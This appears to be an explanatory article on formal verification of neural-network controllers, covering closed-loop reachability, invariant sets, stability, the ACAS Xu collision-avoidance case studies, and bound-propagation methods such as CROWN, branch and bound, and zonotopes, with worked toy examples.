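# Safe output ranges and closed-loop guarantees for neural-network controllers

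## What does it mean for a neural network to control a machine safely?

A controller is the part of a machine that sets what the machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes, how fast an aircraft climbs, or how much torque a motor applies. The plant is the physical system that the controller steers, and engineers describe it by equations for how its state changes. The state is the list of numbers that, together with the controller's output, determines what happens next. For a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, called "closed" because each output of the controller changes the state it reads next.

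In some designs the controller is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that engineers fit by training instead of deriving by hand. They may train it by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning) or by having it imitate an older controller. The trained network is a function π that turns a state x into an output u = π(x), and reading its weights reveals little about what the machine will do. Testing covers only a finite sample of states, while formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every state in a set. The property can concern the network's outputs alone, the states that the closed loop can visit, or the point where the loop settles, and a network can satisfy one of these properties but not another.

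### The sampled loop

Network controllers usually run on digital hardware, so they act at separate moments and not continuously. One control cycle goes like this:

1. Sensors deliver the current state x.
2. The network computes u = π(x).
3. The actuator applies u and holds it constant until the next sample.
4. The plant moves under that constant u to a new state, written x⁺, and the cycle starts again.

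Between samples, the input u is held constant and the plant follows a differential equation, ẋ = g(x, u). At the sampling instants, this motion reduces to a single update, x⁺ = f(x, u). When the network π supplies the input, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). The algorithm in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) follows the same cycle, first computing what the network can output and then where the plant can go.

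The hold in step 3 matters for safety. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives a small example in which a robot at distance p from an obstacle picks a forward velocity v and keeps it for up to T seconds. The robot cannot react during that time, so v is safe only if the distance left after the full period, p − Tv, is at least zero.

Not all verification tools keep this detail. ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" among tools that verify closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that immrax, one of the four entrants in the neural-network category, treats the network's output as continuously updated, so its results apply to a slightly different machine. The choice between a discrete-time plant and a sampled continuous one matters less. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control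 Systems* (2018) identified estimating the network's possible outputs as the difficult step, and found no essential difference between the two kinds of plant after that.

### Starting states, unsafe states and time

A safety claim needs a starting set, an unsafe set and a length of time, called the horizon. The starting set X₀ contains every state in which the machine may begin. The unsafe set contains the states it must never enter, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) defines it as everything outside the safe set.

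The cruise-control benchmark in the ARCH-COMP report is a typical case. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car that follows another car. The starting set is a box of positions and speeds for both cars. A state is unsafe if the gap between the cars is smaller than a fixed margin plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds. At the start, the gap exceeds that requirement by at least half. Then the lead car brakes. The tools have to show that the follower stays out of the unsafe set for the next 5 seconds, during which the network produces 50 outputs, one every 0.1 seconds.

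To answer such a question one follows all permitted starting states at once. In discrete time the recursion is R₀ = X₀ and

R_{t+1} = { f(x, π(x)) : x in R_t },

so that R_t holds every state the loop can occupy after t steps. The union of these sets is the reachable set. The loop is safe up to step N if none of R₀, …, R_N contains an unsafe state. (For a plant in continuous time the states between samples have to be safe as well.)

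Computing the sets R_t exactly is intractable for a realistic network and a nonlinear plant. The standard remedy is to compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true one. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that if this larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the exact system. But a loose over-approximation may overlap the unsafe set when the true reachable set does not, so a failed proof is not evidence that the system is unsafe.

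A finite-horizon guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the horizon ends. In *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, T S, Ghosh and Lohar (2024) proved that a network keeps all four state variables of a cart and pendulum between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second, or 20 control steps, but the proof does not extend to later steps. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that such guarantees cover seconds, while real use lasts minutes or hours, and that the safety of a cruise controller should not depend on the length of the trip.

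An invariant set makes it possible to prove safety over an unbounded horizon without computing infinitely many sets R_t. It is a set S that the closed loop never leaves once inside, so if x is in S, then f(x, π(x)) is in S too. If S contains the whole starting set and no unsafe state, checking this one-step condition for every x in S proves that the closed loop is safe for all time.

The safe set is often not invariant. *CESAR* (2023), a method for computing which actions are safe, uses the example of a train that must not pass an end position. Braking is always allowed, but acceleration is safe only while the remaining distance is large enough. A fast train one metre short of the end is still in the safe set but cannot stop in time, so an invariant set must exclude that state. *CESAR* looks for what it calls a controllable invariant, the states from which at least one control strategy can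 keep the train safe forever. An invariant set for a particular network has to meet a stricter requirement, because that network must choose the right actions itself.

### Three kinds of claim

Let X be a set of inputs, U a set of permitted outputs, and x* the target at which the plant should settle.

| Claim | Formal statement | What a proof has to take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output property | For every x in X, π(x) lies in U. | The network |
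| Closed-loop safety | For every step t up to the horizon, R_t contains no unsafe state. | The network, the plant and the starting set |
| Asymptotic stability | For every r > 0 there is an s > 0 such that a start within s of x* keeps the state within r of x* forever; and from every start close enough to x*, the state converges to x*. | The network, the plant and the target |

Some papers state the input-output property in terms of unsafe outputs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) names a set P of unsafe outputs and requires that no input in X produce one of them, which is the same claim with U as the complement of P. The verification community runs separate contests for the input-output and closed-loop problems. VNN-COMP tests tools on properties of networks in isolation, and ARCH-COMP tests them on closed loops. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer state that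 an input-output analysis alone cannot justify the safety of the controlled system, because it leaves out the feedback through the plant. Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard example of this limitation.

Asymptotic stability requires that a state starting near the equilibrium stay near it and converge to it. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a state that swings far away before returning meets the convergence condition but doesn't stay near. Benchmarks commonly use a weaker requirement, that the system reach a goal region before a deadline. The unicycle benchmark in ARCH-COMP requires a small vehicle to enter a box around the origin within 10 seconds, but not to remain there.

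Safety and stability require different proofs. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes barrier functions, which certify that a system never enters a forbidden region, from Lyapunov functions, which certify that it converges. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes Lyapunov functions as the standard way to prove stability.

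### A plant small enough to check by hand

Take a plant whose state is a single number and whose motion is

x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

The target is x = 0, and the state must satisfy |x| ≤ 1. Without control (u = 0), the plant is unstable because any deviation grows by a fifth at each step. From 0.5, the state moves to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and then 1.037, leaving the safe set at the fourth step.

The original controller is u = −0.7x, which pushes the state back in proportion to its distance from zero. It is easy to write as a ReLU network, the type that verification tools most often handle. Each neuron in such a network forms a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and replaces a negative result by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two neurons with no constants are enough here:

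h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), u = −0.7h₁ + 0.7h₂.

At x = 0.5 the neurons give h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, so u = −0.35. At x = −0.5 they swap roles and u = 0.35. A ReLU network always computes a function made of flat pieces, and in this one the two pieces happen to line up into a single straight line. Substituting the controller into the plant gives the closed loop

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x.

Let X be the interval [−1, 1] and U the interval [−0.7, 0.7]. The input-output property holds because |u| = 0.7|x|, so every input in X produces an output in U. This check doesn't use the number 1.2, which fully describes the plant's own motion.

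To check safety, let the starting set be the whole safe set, [−1, 1]. One step takes any x in this set to 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and therefore inside [−1, 1]. The safe set is thus invariant, and the loop is safe on an unbounded horizon. A tool that over-approximates the next state can prove this if its enclosure fits inside the safe set, as [−0.8, 0.8] does. A cruder tool that returned [−1.3, 1.3] would fail to prove safety, even though the loop is safe.

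Stability follows from the solution x_t = 0.5ᵗx₀. The distance from zero halves at every step, so it never increases, and s = r satisfies the first part of the definition. The halving also means that the state converges to zero. Starting from x = 1, the state is below 0.001 after ten steps, although it never reaches zero exactly.

All three claims hold for this controller, but they do not come as a package. Two other controllers for the same plant satisfy the same input-output property and do worse:

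| Controller | Closed loop | Outputs in [−0.7, 0.7] | Safe on an unbounded horizon | Asymptotically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7x | x⁺ = 0.5x | yes | yes | yes |
| u = −0.2x | x⁺ = x | yes | yes | no |
| u = 0.7x | x⁺ = 1.9x | yes | no | no |

The controller u = −0.2x exactly cancels the growth of the plant, so the state stays where it started. This is safe, but it does not bring the state to zero. The controller u = 0.7x has the wrong sign. Over [−1, 1] it produces the same set of outputs as the original controller, yet it moves the state from 0.6 to 1.14 in one step.

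### Why engineers replace a verified network

Engineers verify the closed loop with the original network, but the machine often runs a controller they have derived from that network by quantizing it (storing its numbers with fewer bits), pruning it (removing weights), distilling it (training a smaller network to imitate it), retraining it or repairing it.

One reason to use a neural network as a controller is to save memory. In airborne collision avoidance, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) describes networks as an attractive way to compress the lookup tables that hold the control policy. But this compression can be unsafe, as *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found for an early prototype.

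The hardware also matters. Training normally uses floating-point numbers, whose binary point moves to suit the size of the value. T S and colleagues point out that many embedded processors have no floating-point unit, and that the computation can be too demanding for them anyway. Engineers therefore use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is stored as an integer with the binary point at an agreed place. According to *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026), this makes chip area, latency and power predictable, but risks overflow when a value is too large for its format. Using fewer bits also increases rounding errors, and *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) finds no generally applicable bound on the resulting error, only analyses for particular network architectures.

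A third motive is the need for updates, because a network in service may turn out to misbehave in some region of states. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) requires the repaired controller to correct the fault while preserving the safety guarantee that the old one had elsewhere, which makes the repair difficult.

Each of these changes produces a new function, but the proof was about the original one. In the worked example, the weight 0.7 has no exact finite binary form, so truncating it to four fractional bits gives 0.6875. If we ignore rounding in the rest of the calculation, the derived controller is u = −0.6875x, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5125x instead of 0.5x. The outputs of the two controllers differ by at most 0.0125 on the safe set.

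Anyone can redo this proof in one line, but the largest network in the benchmarks of T S and colleagues has 20,800 parameters, and verifying its quantized form from scratch is much harder. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert note that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time), and that existing work on it mostly covers input-output properties. They instead verify the idealised network with a margin for error in the proof, then build a fixed-point version whose error stays within that margin.

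## Why can a network pass its input-output tests and still cause a collision?

The standard example from aircraft collision avoidance is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to replace the collision-avoidance system now mandatory on large airliners. Its designers scored each possible advisory in a very large number of encounters and stored the scores in a lookup table. The table needs over 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it that together need under 3 megabytes.

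### What the networks take in and advise

Once a second, the system reads seven quantities about its own aircraft (the ownship) and the other one (the intruder): the distance ρ between them, the intruder's bearing θ, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The previous advisory (five options) and τ (nine values) select one of the 45 networks, and the other five quantities are that network's inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

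In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten input-output properties for these networks and built a solver that either finds an input violating a property or proves that none exists. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The solver proved it for all 42 networks tested. It also proved Property 5, which requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Property 8, on consistency after a weak left turn, was false for the network tested, and the team planned to retrain it. The ten properties became a standard test for verification tools, and *UR4NNV* (2024) still used them.

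These proofs establish little about collision avoidance, as their input ranges show. Property 3 covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second (ft/s) or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. The aircraft close at over 1,900 ft/s, so they pass each other in less than a second, before the next advisory. In that time, a strong turn shifts the ownship sideways by about 22 feet. Even with the largest offsets that the ranges permit, the aircraft pass within 200 feet of each other. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance below 500 feet without vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter covered by property 3 ends in one, whatever the network advises. Property 5 covers aircraft at the same altitude and 250 to 400 feet apart, which already counts as a near mid-air collision.

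The properties are sensible but limited. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call them "only sanity checks" that ought to hold. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran point out that such a property leaves out the plant and constrains only a single execution of the network, while the system keeps running and later advisories can change the outcome.

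### Tracing collisions backward

Bak and Tran made the closed-loop problem about as easy as possible. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows each advisory instantly and exactly. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", it flies straight. A system that fails under these conditions can't be assumed safe under the much harsher ones it would face in real use.

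An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's operating range. The encounter is unsafe if the distance between them ever falls below 500 feet while τ = 0. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at 0 to 1,200 ft/s.

The method depends on rounding the state to a grid before the network runs. Bak and Tran call this state quantization. It is not the quantization of a derived controller, because the network's own numbers keep their full precision. All states in one grid cell now get the same advisory, so a single run of the network settles what happens in the whole cell, however large the network is. Jia and Rinard had used input rounding in this way to check input-output properties. Bak and Tran extended the idea to the closed loop with a search that starts from the collisions and goes back in time:

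1. Divide the unsafe states into small pieces, each with its own range of positions, headings and speeds, and with the advisory that led there.
2. Run the aircraft equations backward for one second under that advisory. At a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so this gives the exact set of predecessors.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell that overlaps this set, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before. Keep the cells where the network does issue the advisory assumed in step 2.
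4. If a kept cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the kept pieces until no predecessors remain.

By the soundness theorem, the quantized closed loop is safe if the backward search from the pieces never reaches a permitted starting state. Any path to a collision must end in one of the pieces, and each backward step includes the path's previous state, so the search cannot miss the path.

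When the proof fails, Bak and Tran take a starting state from the path they found and replay it in the original system, without rounding. If there is no collision, they halve the grid spacing and search again. Their completeness theorem proves that this process ends with either a safe quantized system or a real collision in the original one. The main argument is that if a small ball of starting states all follow the same advisories into a collision, they fill a region of nonzero volume among the unsafe states, and a fine enough grid will have a piece entirely inside that region.

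However, the two outcomes concern different systems. A safety proof holds for a controller with the rounding built in, and the original may still be unsafe. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone in half a second, so the analysis can miss a collision that happens between checks. Bak and Tran say standard techniques could extend the method to continuous time, but their proofs don't include this.

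### The collisions it found

The first grid had spacings of 500 feet, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 pieces. The search found unsafe paths within a minute, and the same starting states led to collisions in the original system too. Bak and Tran describe four encounters from the unrounded system in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Altitude | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
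| 140 | 1,113 | same | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the slow ownship does not get clear. |
| 114 | 1,100 | same | The ownship is already clear, and the network turns it back into the intruder's path. |
| 964 | 1,198 | same after 75 seconds | The network keeps advising a right turn through the last seconds, and the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart. |
| 111 | 390 | same | The intruder's bearing wraps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. |

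In the second encounter, the most troubling one, the intruder starts 61,462 feet away, almost directly behind the ownship and flying nearly ten times as fast. If both aircraft flew straight on, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart. The network first advises "clear of conflict", then switches to a weak right turn at a distance of 54,540 feet. Each weak-right advisory changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees, but the network repeats it for 47 seconds, turning the ownship by 70 degrees. It then advises mostly strong right turns, and 61 seconds after the start the aircraft are 253.5 feet apart. The collision results from the whole sequence of advisories, which a property of one network execution cannot express.

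Random testing rarely turns up such cases. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters, as many as researchers had used to evaluate the original compression. At equal altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one batch in fourteen would be expected to contain a collision. Evaluators also tend to score these systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without them. Bak and Tran point out that a system can score well this way while causing collisions that would not have happened without it.

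Many of the unsafe cases paired a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran assumed that the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Using a grid of 250 feet, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proves the quantized system safe in that band, which is less than a fifth of the ownship's speed range. The lower speed limit can't be reduced by much, because the collision at 964 ft/s lies just below it. Assuming a slow intruder instead does not rule out collisions, as the last row of the table shows.

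### Collision probabilities from the aircraft model

Bak and Tran's analysis gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the system is safe, assuming that aircraft move exactly as modelled. If a model also allows for late responses and wrong manoeuvres, some unlikely sequence of them will usually end in a collision, so a yes-or-no analysis would find the system unsafe. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Sydney Katz (not the Katz of *Reluplex*), Julian and colleagues (2021) instead bound the probability of a collision. Their networks come from VerticalCAS, an open-source system that advises climbs and descents and is loosely based on ACAS X.

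They divide the states into cells and run a verification tool on each cell c to find the set A_c of advisories that the network could issue somewhere in it. Where a cell allows several advisories, they split it further, down to a minimum size. The sets A_c then become the action sets of a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A cell that overlaps the collision zone gets P(c) = 1. For every other cell,

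P(c) = max over a in A_c of Σ T(c′ | c, a) P(c′),

where the sum runs over all cells c′ and T(c′ | c, a) is the probability of moving from c to c′ under advisory a. If one outcome could land in several cells, its whole probability goes to the worst of them. Both this rule and the maximum push the result upward, so P(c) is an upper bound on the true probability under the aircraft model.

The aircraft model's collision probabilities replace the human grading used in *Reluplex*, so nobody has to decide beforehand which advisory is correct in a given cell. Suppose the network could advise either a climb or a descent in some cell, and the model gives a collision probability of 0.01 after the climb and 0.30 after the descent. The cell gets the higher value, 0.30, and an engineer knows to remove the descent as a possible output there.

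Katz and colleagues use a fairly pessimistic model. The ownship responds to each advisory a second late, and when told to climb or descend, it accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. Forty seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the collision probability is below 0.0605 for every starting state, and below 0.0473 when both aircraft are in level flight. The full computation took about 10 days on nine processor cores.

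The bound depends heavily on how finely the cells are divided. In a smaller version of the problem, with the intruder's descent rate fixed, the first division gave a useless bound of 1.0, and splitting the cells further in the critical regions lowered it to 0.0268. A bound of 6 percent per encounter can't support certification, but much of the risk seems to come from the assumed responses of the aircraft, since the lookup table gives only slightly lower probabilities under the same aircraft model.

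### Does it matter that these were prototypes?

Nobody flies the networks that Bak and Tran examined, and they put "early prototype" in their title. Julian and Kochenderfer built open-source stand-ins because some of the ACAS X systems were still under development and not public. The collisions are therefore not evidence against equipment in service. Bak and Tran also ran only the networks, not the original table, so their cases don't show whether the compression introduced the fault or the table already had it.

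Even so, the input-output properties are not enough to ensure safety. The encounter in which the ownship turns back into the intruder's path involves the three networks for τ = 0 after "clear of conflict", weak right and strong right. *Reluplex* had proved property 3 for all three.

Other closed-loop analyses of the ACAS Xu networks have had better results under narrower conditions, including fixed speeds, so a "safe" verdict on this benchmark means little without its speed range. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) followed the encounters forward in time, including the moments between samples. They fixed the speeds at 700 ft/s for the ownship and 600 ft/s for the intruder, with both aircraft at the same altitude and the intruder first detected at 8,000 feet. In about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3 percent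 of the starting states. The remaining 9.7 percent are unproved, and the hardest cases were intruders approaching from the left or right. Bak and Tran themselves got a complete proof for the quantized system in about a minute when they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s.

### Deriving the property from the plant

An input-output property can imply safety, but only if its permitted outputs are derived from the plant's dynamics. Take a set S of states that contains no unsafe state, and for each x in S let U(x) contain only outputs u for which the next state f(x, u) is also in S. If π(x) lies in U(x) for every x in S, then S is an invariant set of the closed loop. This condition on π is still an input-output property, and a verifier can check it without a model of the aircraft, because S and U(x) already account for the equations of motion. The ten ACAS Xu properties are not derived from the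 dynamics. Each covers a region picked by hand, and even together they do not confine the aircraft to a safe set.

In the small plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, let S be [−1, 1]. At x = 1, the next state would be 1.2 without control, so the controller must output a value between −2.2 and −0.2 to keep the state in S. The original controller outputs −0.7, which is within this range. The controller u = 0.7x met the fixed requirement |u| ≤ 0.7, but it outputs 0.7 here, which moves the state to 1.9, outside S.

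In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked networks for VerticalCAS, accepting an advisory only if, after one second of following it, a later one could still prevent a collision. Of 42,032 queries about the networks, 3,957 found an unacceptable advisory where an acceptable one existed. These advisories may not all lead to collisions because, as Katz and colleagues note, the closed loop may never reach some of the states involved.

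## How are a network's output range and the system's reachable states computed?

For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the safe set [−1, 1] is invariant if −1 ≤ 1.2x + π(x) ≤ 1 for every x in it. Checking this condition requires guaranteed bounds on the network's output over an interval of states. Reachability analysis needs such bounds at every control step, so this section starts with methods for bounding the output of the network alone.

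### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. The lower bound uses the opposite choices. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the bounds of its input gives the bounds of its output.

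The original network, u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x), causes no trouble. For x in [−1, 1], both neurons range over [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.7, 0.7], which is the exact output range. Now write the same controller with different weights:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x + 2), u = −1.4h₁ + 0.7h₂.

On [−1, 1] neither sum is negative, so u = −1.4(x + 1) + 0.7(x + 2) = −0.7x as before. But interval propagation gives h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [1, 3], and therefore

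−1.4·2 + 0.7·1 = −2.1 ≤ u ≤ −1.4·0 + 0.7·3 = 2.1.

This range is three times as wide as the true one. Its lower limit combines h₁ = 2, which happens only at x = 1, with h₂ = 1, which happens only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent although both depend on the same x, and in a deep network the error can grow with each layer. The method takes little computation, about as much as running the network twice.

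The same weakness affects the safety condition even when the output range is exact. Over [−1, 1], the term 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2] and u lies in [−0.7, 0.7]. Adding the intervals puts the next state in [−1.9, 1.9], but its true range is [−0.5, 0.5].

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a widely used verification method, bounds each neuron between two straight lines instead of two constants. If the input z of a ReLU neuron ranges over [l, r] with l < 0 < r, then

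αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

A neuron with l ≥ 0 outputs z, and one with r ≤ 0 outputs zero, so neither needs approximation. CROWN starts from the expression to be bounded and works back through the layers. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only the input x remains. The result is a linear bound a·x + b, and the signs of the entries of a determine which corners of a box give its largest and smallest values. In the rewritten network, both neurons are active throughout [−1, 1], so the method recovers u = −0.7x exactly.

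In the original network both neurons can switch on or off within [−1, 1]. To bound the next state 1.2x − 0.7h₁ + 0.7h₂ from above, use h₁ ≥ αx and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2:

x⁺ ≤ 1.2x − 0.7αx + 0.35(1 − x) = (0.85 − 0.7α)x + 0.35.

With α = 0, the bound reaches 1.2 at x = 1, so the safety proof fails. With α = 1, it becomes 0.15x + 0.35, which is at most 0.5, the true maximum. The lower bound follows by symmetry. For bounding the output alone, α = 0 is better because it gives the exact limit u ≤ 0.7, while α = 1 gives only u ≤ 1.4. The slopes that give the tightest output bound therefore differ from those that best prove the loop safe, which is a good reason to bound the network and plant as one expression.

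An extension, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early makes the result less precise but still sound. The method takes more computation than intervals because the limits [l, r] of each switching neuron need a separate backward pass, but a graphics processor can run many of these passes at once.

### Exact answers and their cost

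Mixed-integer programming avoids the approximation by giving each switching neuron a binary variable δ, equal to 1 when the neuron is active. Four linear constraints then describe h = ReLU(z) exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ rδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and δ = 0 forces h = 0. A solver can then maximise 1.2x + u subject to these constraints. The original network has four combinations of the two binary variables. One covers x ≥ 0 and gives a maximum of 0.5, another covers x ≤ 0 and gives 0, and the remaining two allow only x = 0. With k switching neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. Solvers rule out many early, but the worst-case solving time is still exponential in k.

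Neural network verification is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note, so no known method is fast on every network. A violating input is easy to check once found, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. This is because ReLU networks can encode logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes their logical "or", since it equals 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be zero forces an input in [0, 1] to be 0 or 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve every logical satisfiability problem quickly.

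Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with case splitting. Li and colleagues describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN uses it to prove that an expression F is positive on a box:

1. Compute a linear lower bound of F on the box.
2. If the minimum of that bound is positive, the box is finished.
3. Otherwise, split the box and return to step 1 for each part.

In the small plant, fix α = 0 and take F = 1 − (1.2x + u). The first lower bound on F is −0.2, which is inconclusive. After a split at x = 0, neither neuron can switch within either half, so the linear bounds become exact and both halves pass. A verifier may also split on a neuron instead of the input, treating its active and inactive cases separately. The β in the name refers to the multipliers that include this restriction on the neuron in the linear bounds.

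α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Since F can be any expression built from supported operations, the same routine also checks Lyapunov conditions. But halving a box along each of n dimensions produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, so splitting the input works best with few state variables.

### How errors grow around the loop

To enclose the reachable set R_t at each step, a tool bounds the network's output over the current enclosure, passes the states and outputs through the plant equations, and encloses the result for the next step. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) show by induction that this method is sound. If the current enclosure contains every state reachable at the current step, and the next enclosure contains every successor of the states in the current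 one, then the next enclosure contains every state reachable at the next step.

However, soundness doesn't keep the enclosures small. Suppose the small plant starts in [−0.1, 0.1] and the tool stores only one interval for x and another for u. An interval of half-width r then grows to 1.2r + 0.7r = 1.9r in one step, while the true set shrinks to 0.5r:

| Step | Separate intervals | Zonotope | True set |
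|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.100 | ±0.100 | ±0.100 |
| 1 | ±0.190 | ±0.085 | ±0.050 |
| 2 | ±0.361 | ±0.072 | ±0.025 |
| 3 | ±0.686 | ±0.061 | ±0.013 |
| 4 | ±1.303 | ±0.052 | ±0.006 |

By step 4 the interval analysis can no longer rule out a violation, although the true reachable set is over 200 times smaller than the computed one. The factor 1.9 is the growth rate under u = 0.7x, a controller with the same output range as the actual one but the wrong sign. Because the analysis ignores how u depends on x, its bounds must cover that controller too.

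Splitting the state set into smaller intervals restores part of the link between the state and the control input. On an interval [a, b] of nonnegative states, the next state lies between 1.2a − 0.7b and 1.2b − 0.7a. This gives [−0.1, 0.85] for [0.5, 1] and [−0.35, 0.6] for [0, 0.5]. These two intervals and their mirror images cover [−1, 1], and every next state lies in [−0.85, 0.85], so the safe set [−1, 1] is invariant.

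The zonotope column keeps the link by using shared symbols. A zonotope is a set of the form c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, where c and the gᵢ are fixed vectors and each symbol αᵢ ranges over [−1, 1]. (These symbols have nothing to do with the CROWN slopes.) Write the starting state as x = α. The band between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5 contains ReLU(x), so h₁ = 0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25β, where the new symbol β stands for the unknown position within the band. Treating h₂ in the same way, with its own symbol γ, gives

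u = −0.7α − 0.175β + 0.175γ, x⁺ = 0.5α − 0.175β + 0.175γ.

The α in u cancels most of the α in 1.2x, so the next state can be bounded within ±0.85 without any splitting. Each further step multiplies the half-width by at most 0.85.

Zonotopes also avoid the wrapping effect, which arises when a tool encloses every set in a box aligned with the axes. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees and the tool boxes the result, the side grows by a factor of √2. After eight such steps the box is 16 times too wide, although the true square never changed size. With a zonotope, the tool can compute the rotation exactly, because a linear map only changes c and the vectors gᵢ. Products of states are harder to handle because they create terms such as α₁α₂. Polynomial zonotopes can store these terms, but the representation keeps growing, so tools regularly merge terms, which loses some precision.

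A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error. This preserves curved relationships that a single zonotope can't represent, but the enclosure can be loose on wide sets. A function's Taylor series converges only as far as its nearest singularity, which may lie in the complex plane. For 1/(1 + 25x²) the singularities are at ±0.2i, so the series around zero diverges beyond |x| = 0.2. On [−1, 1] at degree 10, Xie and Alanwar find that the Taylor enclosure is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Taylor models have the same problem with sigmoid functions that switch sharply between control modes. If the dynamics are already polynomial, neither approximation is needed, and the two methods gave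 identical enclosures in 280 paired runs.

Linear bounds can span several time steps too. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that treats the network and the plant equations over the whole horizon as one large expression. By default, CLIPPER encloses each R_t in a box and starts the next step from that box, which is fast but drops the relations between variables and between steps. If a box fails the safety check, CLIPPER bounds the state at that step directly in terms of the starting state. It can also split the set at an intermediate step. It must then compute new boxes for each part over the rest of the run, because a part's linear bounds hold only for trajectories that pass through that part.

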